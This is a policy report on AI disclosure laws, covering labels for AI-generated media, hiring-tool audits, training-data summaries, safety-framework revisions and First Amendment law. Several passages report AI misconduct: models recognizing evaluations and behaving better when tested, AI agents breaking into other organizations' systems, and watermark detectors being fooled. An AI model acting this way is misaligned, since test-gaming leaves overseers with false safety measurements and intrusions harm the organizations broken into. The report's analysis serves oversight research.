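Indicator, a publication about online deception, has tested platforms by posting AI-made pictures and videos. In its first audit, in October 2025, it found that five platforms labeled only 169 of 516 posts. Most had improved by March 2026, when LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Instagram labeled 15 of 105.

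*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, run on September 21, 2026, with 17 files from ten AI tools. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labeled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram did best this time, with 14 of 17, and X did worst, with 7 of 17. The tests used different tools and few files, so Instagram's improvement may be smaller than it looks.

Uploading an untouched file is an easy test, because nobody has tried to hide where it came from. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 real posts, found by searching for subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump. Of the 43 deepfakes they identified, only 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few posts, the true share could easily be as low as a fifth or as high as nearly half. The researchers counted only content with clear signs of fakery, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.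 The deepfakes in their whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

Platforms now find more AI-generated content themselves. In 2025, creators had applied all but one of the TikTok labels recorded in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025). By August 2026, creators had applied only 37% of TikTok labels, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues. But people can miss a label even when a platform applies it. On Instagram, 40% of labels were visible only to users who opened the post's description.

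The EU's marking rules may improve these figures, but that depends on whether the marks last and whether platforms read them.

### Do the marks survive?

AI tools mark their output in two main ways. They can add metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture. Content Credentials, an industry standard, are digitally signed metadata. Tools can also add a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which changes the picture itself in a way that software can detect but people can't see.

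A screenshot creates a new file without the original's metadata, and platforms often remove metadata too. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts, most of the original marks were gone, though Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect their own companies' marks. So when someone saves a video from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform may have no mark it can read. Only TikTok consistently added a mark recording its own label to downloaded files.

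A mark is also useless if the platform doesn't check for it. Of the 17 test files, 15 carried machine-readable marks, but TikTok labeled neither of the two OpenAI files, even though they carried several marks. Platforms could fix this without new technology, since other platforms already read the same marks.

Watermarks that survive ordinary copying may still fail when someone tries to defeat them. In August 2026, Indicator looked for public detection tools from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

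### What a missing label suggests

People may take the absence of a label as a sign that an image is real. Suppose a feed contains 100 images, 20 of them made with AI, and a third of those 20 (about 7) are labeled. Of the 93 unlabeled images, 13 are AI-made, so a viewer who assumes that unlabeled images are real will be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% if nothing were labeled. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that an image is real.

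Pawelczyk and colleagues found that participants who had seen labels on some images became slightly more likely to believe that the unlabeled ones were real, by about 2 points on the 100-point scale. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that labeling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made participants more likely to believe false claims that came with real, unlabeled photographs.

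Some of the extra trust is deserved, because most unlabeled images in such a feed are real. In the German experiment, belief rose by 2.4 points for real photographs and by 1.1 points for unlabeled AI images, though the increase for AI images could have been due to chance. Even if belief in every unlabeled fake rose by 2 points, labels would do more good than harm in the feed of 100 images. They would lower belief by 9 points for each of the 7 labeled fakes, a total of 63, and raise it by 2 points for each of the 13 unlabeled ones, a total of 26.

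However, that calculation treats all fakes as equally harmful, and people who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid labels. Better coverage would not fully solve this problem. If platforms labeled 18 of the 20 AI images, only 2 of the 82 unlabeled images would be fake, or about 2%. Viewers would then have good reason to trust an unlabeled image, which would make the two remaining fakes more convincing.

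## Do AI companies comply, and has disclosure changed their conduct?

Large AI developers now publish many of the documents the law requires, but often late and without all the required detail. Nobody has shown that publishing them has made their models safer or fairer. The best-studied AI disclosure law applies to employers in New York City, and outsiders can't tell which employers are breaking it.

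### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer that uses one of these tools must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias, post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from each group. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. The city makes employers publish the ratios but doesn't require any particular result.

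In late 2023, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students spend up to half an hour per employer searching for its audits and notices, much as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

An employer with no visible audit hasn't necessarily broken the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software and only one may need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how much a hiring manager relies on a score. Others with no visible audit might not use such a tool, might still be waiting for an auditor, or might have posted the audit on an obscure page. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null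 compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Some employers probably had audits that they chose not to publish. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Employers therefore had a reason to withhold unfavorable audits, and because they could decide whether to publish, most of the audits they posted would be favorable.

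The posted audits also have gaps. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analyzed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. One common problem was missing data on applicants' race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. If another 20 women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often be hiding a violation of this rule.

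The city did little to find violations. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Complaints are also a weak basis for enforcing this law because an applicant who gets no notice is unlikely to know that software rejected her.

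The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department's overall enforcement as increasingly aggressive under a new commissioner, but that doesn't show the department has begun to pursue employers over hiring tools.

Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because nobody knows which employers use the tools. One employer did tell them that it uses such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. This helped applicants only if the people who screened them instead were fairer than the tools, and the law doesn't require audits of human recruiters.

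### Training-data summaries

Compliance with the EU's rule requiring public summaries of training data is easier to check, because the rule clearly applies to the major developers. It took effect for new models on August 2, 2025. Five months later, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, could not find any summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. Models released before the rule took effect have until August 2027, but OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released new models since then, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025).

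On August 7, 2026, five days after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported that many more developers had published summaries. By early December the lab had found 80 summaries, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency* page. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines persuaded companies to publish, though some of the increase must have come from developers releasing new models that needed summaries.

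The lab also listed 46 models that it thinks still lack a summary. That count is preliminary and depends on when a new version of a model needs its own summary. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, applies its description of the training data to all later releases in the model's life cycle.

The lab grades each summary on transparency (how clear and complete it is) and usefulness (whether people could act on it). Several small open projects, such as the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, earned A grades. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's summary for Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+.

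The summaries got low grades for usefulness partly because they left out details about their sources. As of August, no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the official template asks for the most heavily used domains. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which version, so an illustrator could not check whether that version included her site. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI, for instance, had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act.

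A summary can get a C without breaking the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues, who designed the grading method, treat optional fields as mandatory and decide for themselves how much weight each answer gets. But a summary that leaves out the list of domains omits something the template requires. The omission also helps xAI in California, where a detailed European summary would have weakened its claim that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets. According to the lab, the news outlet Euractiv has reported that the EU's AI Office is investigating whether the summaries comply.

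No independent review of the summaries posted under AB 2013 appears to exist. AI CERTs, a certification company, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Stability, Midjourney and Character.AI among the developers that published one by the January deadline, and describes most of the documents as high-level. These would be harder to grade than the European summaries because California has no official template.

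### Safety frameworks that change

The major developers had little trouble meeting SB 53's basic publication duties. Anthropic published *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) on December 19, 2025, 13 days before the law took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), developers that already publish the required information in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, would comply by continuing to do so. The existence of these documents is therefore weak evidence that the law changed developers' conduct.

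Some AI developers have revised their published safety commitments without fully disclosing what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared each new version with what the company had said about its changes. Seven developers had revised their frameworks, and eight of the revisions he traced came with some explanation. Those eight contained 392 material changes. The explanations omitted 30% of these changes and described another 34% only in general terms, for instance by naming a group of commitments without saying which ones had changed or how.

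Across the twelve revisions Zhu traced, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. It dropped the number and the dates, but its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

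Some of the weakened commitments may have been impractical, and developers also added 173 new commitments. The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu made the final judgments himself and used language models only to check them. The models' judgments often differed from his on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, but using theirs instead changed the overall results by only a few points.

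SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its reasons when it makes a material change, but not to list what changed. Companies left 60% of changes unclear in the three revisions they completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five they completed after. That is too few revisions to show that the law made companies less open, but the figures give no sign that it helped. A marked-up copy of the old text would let readers see every edit. Anthropic is the only developer that has published such copies, for five of its seven revisions but not for the largest.

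Even when a framework's promises are clear, readers usually can't check whether the developer keeps them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardized external audits exist. Illinois will start requiring audits in 2028.

### Is the industry becoming more open?

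The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of about 41 out of 100. The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, so most of that gain disappeared within a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

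Part of the drop comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But adding companies can't lower the scores of those already in the index, and Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had released before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs reported the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, even though its overall score has risen sharply since 2023.

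The scores also depend on how much a company cooperates. The researchers asked each company to submit a report on its practices and searched for the information themselves if it didn't. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. The index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ended up in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

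The 2025 index is more useful as a baseline for judging the new laws than as evidence of their effects, because it came out in December 2025, before SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect and before the EU could impose fines. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than other companies, but this may be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

### What a published safety test leaves out

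Developers disclose more about their safety tests than about their data, but readers may learn less from the results than they expect because the company usually chooses the test, runs it and decides how to describe it. Wan and colleagues found that companies often described their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat a test, and that only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release.

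No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has already seen the questions can do well without the general ability the test is meant to measure. For instance, a model that has learned to refuse 100 well-known dangerous requests may still answer them when they are reworded.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 4% of real conversations but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes three-quarters of the tests, the company will measure a rate of 1%. The company could publish that figure honestly, and a regulator could confirm that it ran the test as described, but the real rate would still be four times as high.

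### Has disclosure led to action?

The most serious consequences so far have followed disclosures about failures. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems. California sued OpenAI in November, and in early December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies.

The public announcements appear to have been voluntary. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require developers to report certain incidents to authorities, not to the public. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident leaves out most break-ins. The AI Act may have required a confidential report, depending on whether the break-ins counted as serious incidents. The companies may also have announced the break-ins because they expected that the victims or journalists would otherwise do so first.

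These cases show that authorities can act on a disclosure, but the law probably didn't require these announcements, so the cases don't show that mandatory disclosure works. The cases may even discourage openness, because a company that sees its rivals face a lawsuit and an investigation after admitting a failure has a reason to keep quiet about its own, unless the law requires everyone to report.

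It is too early to say whether the lawsuit or the investigations will change how the companies test their agents. Elsewhere, the visible effects are mostly on paperwork. Around the time fines became possible, developers published many more of the training-data summaries that EU law requires, but nobody has shown that any developer changed the data it trains on as a result.

No study appears to have measured the causal effect of an AI transparency law on developers' conduct, and doing so would be difficult. The researchers who studied mine safety could compare companies that had to report to investors with similar companies that didn't. But SB 53 applied to all the largest developers on the same day, and the companies it leaves out are much smaller or train less powerful models. A researcher could compare the same developers before and after the law, but their models, customers and the other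 laws they face were also changing.

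## Can a disclosure law be both constitutional and useful?

A disclosure law can be both constitutional and useful, most easily when it requires a specific fact about a product, such as its calorie count, measured the same way for every company. This is harder for AI because nobody has agreed on what to measure. Legislators also need to consider usefulness when they draft the law. Under the Central Hudson test, a law must directly advance its aim, so a disclosure requirement that changes nothing is easier to strike down.

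### When the government must prove an effect

The clearest example is the D.C. Circuit's *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012), which concerned an earlier set of cigarette warnings than the one the Fifth Circuit upheld in 2024. The FDA had chosen nine pictures, including a crying woman and a man smoking through a hole in his throat, and added the phone number 1-800-QUIT-NOW. Two of the three judges thought the pictures aimed more to provoke emotion than to convey facts, so they applied the Central Hudson test instead of Zauderer review.

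The FDA had said it wanted to reduce smoking, so the judges looked for evidence that the pictures would do so. The agency had tested the pictures on 18,000 people online, but it showed people the warnings only once and asked about their intentions. It also cited Canada, where the smoking rate was 24% in the year before picture warnings appeared and 21% two years later. But Canada had also raised cigarette taxes and restricted public smoking in the same period. For the United States, the FDA estimated a reduction of 0.088%, which it admitted was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The majority concluded that the agency had not provided "a shred of evidence" that the pictures would reduce smoking.

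The FDA also said it wanted to communicate health risks effectively. The majority called that aim too vague and asked, "'effective' in what sense?" Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting, considered informing smokers a separate goal and thought the evidence for it was sufficient, except for the phone number. She has a good point, because a person can want to know about a danger and still decide to accept it. But the majority had reason to worry that a government could always succeed if it only had to deliver its message.

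A state's choice of aim largely determines how much evidence it needs. A state that requires calorie counts in order to reduce obesity may need to show more than a reduction of 11 calories per meal, but it has a much easier case if its aim is to let diners know what they are ordering.

The D.C. Circuit made a similar demand for evidence in the conflict-minerals case, *National Association of Manufacturers v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. The government argued that the disclosures would ease a humanitarian crisis in the Congo, a theory the majority called "entirely unproven". Congress had held no hearings on the provision's likely impact before passing it. Companies faced an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion in initial costs, and some reports suggested that the law had put Congolese miners out of work. The majority added that the rule would fail even under the lenient test.

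A state would have much the same problem if it defended safety frameworks as a way to prevent catastrophes, since nobody has shown that publishing the frameworks prevents them. It could more easily show that the frameworks tell customers what precautions a developer takes.

### What counts as proof under the lenient test

Two years after the cigarette ruling, the full D.C. Circuit overruled the part that had limited *Zauderer* review to preventing deception, in *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014). The court explained that this test requires little proof because, if the government only wants customers to know a fact about a product, a well-designed disclosure achieves that by reaching them. Detailed evidence of effectiveness is therefore "hardly necessary".

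The government still needed an adequate reason for requiring labels that told customers where their meat came from. The court relied partly on the history of such labels, which Congress had required on other goods since 1890. It also cited surveys, including one in which 71% to 73% of consumers said they would pay for the information, although the Agriculture Department had warned that people exaggerate in such surveys. One legislator had described how the cantaloupe market collapsed after a contamination scare because shoppers couldn't tell which melons came from the affected country. This evidence would not have proved that labels change what people buy.

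Kavanaugh warned in his separate opinion that consumer curiosity alone does not justify a mandatory disclosure. Some customers might want to know the politics of a business's owners, for example, but that would not justify making the business reveal them. AI disclosures lack a long history, so a state would benefit from evidence that buyers have needed a particular fact and could not get it.

The FDA did better on free speech grounds with its revised cigarette warnings. It said their purpose was to improve public understanding of the risks of smoking, and it tested whether they did. The Fifth Circuit (2024) accepted this without requiring proof that fewer people would smoke. The court left the companies' criticisms of the studies for a separate review under administrative law.

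That review has gone badly for the FDA, and no picture warnings are in force seventeen years after Congress ordered them. *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026), from the legal blog Regulatory Oversight, reports that a federal judge in Georgia threw out the rule because the agency had not disclosed key data while writing it. Mealey's *Government Says Vacatur Of Tobacco Graphic Warnings Rule Was Improper* (2026) reports that these were raw data from studies of the warnings' effectiveness. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit also kept the rule suspended because the FDA had required eleven warnings when Congress had listed nine.

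A plain factual notice may need little evidence to survive a First Amendment challenge. A recent New York law requires businesses that advertise prices set by an algorithm using a customer's personal data to say, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" (Clark Hill, *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*). In its complaint, the National Retail Federation (2025) argued that the law rested on a "speculative fear" and that no facts showed such pricing harms consumers. Judge Jed Rakoff upheld the law in October 2025 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*, 2025). He dismissed the suit before the state had to produce evidence.

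The lenient test thus protects useful disclosures whose effects would be hard to measure, but it also protects disclosures that nobody uses.

### Why the safest disclosures can be the least useful

A law is easier to defend if it lets companies describe their own practices in their own words. For example, the Second Circuit found New York's Hateful Conduct Law constitutional under a reading that lets a social media network comply by publishing a policy of ignoring every complaint. A law that accepts a training-data summary mentioning only "public internet data" is similarly easy to defend, but the summary is hard to use.

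Standard measures let customers compare products, but someone has to choose what to measure. A developer could object that the state's test of "bias" reflects a contested idea of fairness. In the cigarette case, the Fifth Circuit said that a government may require a company to give its reasons for buying back shares, but may not make it "undertake contextual analyses, weighing and balancing many factors" to produce a statement. Texas had tried to do something similar by making booksellers rate books for sexual content. The cigarette companies had no such objection because the FDA had already weighed the factors.

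A state could do the same for AI. If an agency wrote detailed scoring rules for a test, the developer would only have to report the result. The developer could still criticize the test, but it would not have to adopt a disputed opinion to complete the form.

### What each design choice gains and loses

A law that requires developers to disclose facts is more likely to survive a court challenge than one that requires judgments, and outsiders can check facts more easily. But a hospital may not know whether a 3% error rate is acceptable, and the developer's judgment would help. A law can require the error rate and let the developer add its own conclusion, though some developers will add nothing or only reassurance.

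A disclosure law can let developers describe their models in their own words or require them to fill in a fixed form. Free text avoids making a company repeat the state's words, but each developer can describe whatever makes its model look best. A form with blanks for numbers lets readers compare models without dictating what opinions developers express. The form's main practical weakness is that a test that distinguishes good models from bad ones this year may be too easy next year, so an agency would need the power to update the form.

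A law can require companies to disclose information to the public or only to a regulator. A confidential filing can contain more detail, but it helps only if officials act on it. American mines became safer after investors saw their records, even though a regulator already had them. A law could require both, with the full results going to an agency and a few figures published, but the government would still have to defend the publication requirement against a free-speech challenge.

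Letting developers redact trade secrets weakens a takings claim, but it also lets them hide embarrassing information. A legislature could prohibit redaction of a few items, such as a final test score, and allow it elsewhere. These items should reveal little about how the developer built the model.

A disclosure law can let companies report on themselves or require an audit. Self-reporting is cheap, but the company checks its own work. An audit makes the figures more believable, but its higher cost could be an undue burden on a small developer. The free-speech risk is small if the state itself publishes the auditor's report. An audit can still mislead if the rules leave out inconvenient data, as New York City's rules for hiring tools did.

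Sokhansanj and Arnold advise connecting disclosures to an AI product and to what helps customers evaluate it, which makes a court more likely to treat the disclosure as commercial speech. The state must then defend the law on the consumer purpose it stated, because judges applying the Central Hudson test may not replace the government's stated interests with better ones.

**A record of evidence** from hearings, surveys and trials of draft notices helps defend a disclosure law under either commercial-speech test. Gathering it takes time, and the results may be unwelcome, as the FDA's own estimate was. But if the evidence shows that people don't understand a draft notice, the legislature can fix it before companies have to use it.

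### Redrafting a weak clause

Suppose a bill says, "A developer shall disclose the model's risks of bias and catastrophe."

The clause doesn't define either risk, so a developer can't tell what it must disclose. It makes developers describe both risks as the state does, as if every model had them. The problem is worse if "bias" includes political bias. Branum calls a disclosure "speech about speech" when it burdens protected expression, such as editorial decisions. One of her examples is making an AI developer disclose how it trains a model to avoid hate speech or political misinformation, and she thinks courts could apply strict scrutiny to such a requirement. She also warns that "ideological balance" may not be a legitimate government interest.

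The clause would also be nearly useless. A developer could write, "Like all AI systems, our model may reflect biases in its training data and could be misused." That is true of every model, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between them. The clause doesn't specify who the disclosure is for, what test supports it or when the developer must update it.

A better draft would separate the two risks, because different people need to know about them:

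1. A developer that sells a model for screening job applicants must give each business customer the model's selection rate for each sex and race on the agency's standard set of test applications.
2. Before releasing a model, a large developer must have an independent tester run the agency's test of dangerous requests. It must publish the percentage for which the model gave usable instructions.
3. The tester must follow the agency's published scoring rules, keep the questions secret and send the full results to the agency in confidence.
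4. The developer must name the version tested, and repeat the test after any major change to the model.
5. The developer may add its own explanation. It need not say that its model is biased, safe or dangerous.

The first provision supports laws against employment discrimination, so a court is more likely to review it leniently. The standard applications would all state the applicant's sex and race, so no data would be missing. But a model that treats these invented applicants fairly might still treat real ones unfairly.

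The second provision replaces a prediction about catastrophe with a test result. If one model gives usable instructions for 15 of 500 dangerous requests and another for 60, customers will see 3% and 12%. The agency and the tester, rather than the developer, decide what counts as dangerous or usable. A court might still find that the figure is too unrelated to the model's sale to be commercial speech. The agency would already have the result, so if a court blocked the requirement that developers publish the figure, the legislature could authorize the agency to publish it.

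The redraft covers much less than the original, omitting, for example, bias in lending and the danger that people will lose control of a model. A model might also behave better during a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. Before passing the bill, the legislature could ask business buyers to choose between models with and without these figures. If the figures didn't affect their choices, the legislature would need a better measure or a different reason to require publication.

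Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed disclosure law can lead to a precedent that makes better laws harder to defend.

### Regulating conduct instead

A state could regulate developers' conduct instead of requiring disclosures, which would also protect people who don't read disclosures. Even the judges who rejected picture warnings on cigarettes in 2012 accepted that the government could use taxes and regulation to make smoking prohibitively expensive. A rule requiring developers to protect their model weights from theft raises few free-speech problems.

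Laws that regulate conduct offer less of a legal advantage when the conduct is a model's output, as xAI's challenge to Colorado's discrimination law illustrates. A state has a stronger legal position when it regulates an employer's hiring decisions than when it regulates the opinions in a chatbot's answers.

A direct rule also requires the regulator to know more. Suppose the legislature banned any model that gave usable instructions for more than 1% of dangerous requests. It would have to know whether the test predicts real harm and whether 1% is low enough. A developer might meet the limit by making its model refuse almost every question about viruses, including those from doctors. If the legislature set the limit too high, dangerous models could pass and appear to have official approval.

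Direct limits on credit-card fees worked well because Congress knew which fees to restrict. Legislators know enough to regulate some AI conduct this way, such as discrimination in hiring or careless storage of model weights. For dangerous instructions, they could require the standard test now and set a limit after seeing several years of results. Developers might then hold back on improving their scores, because better results could lead to a stricter limit.
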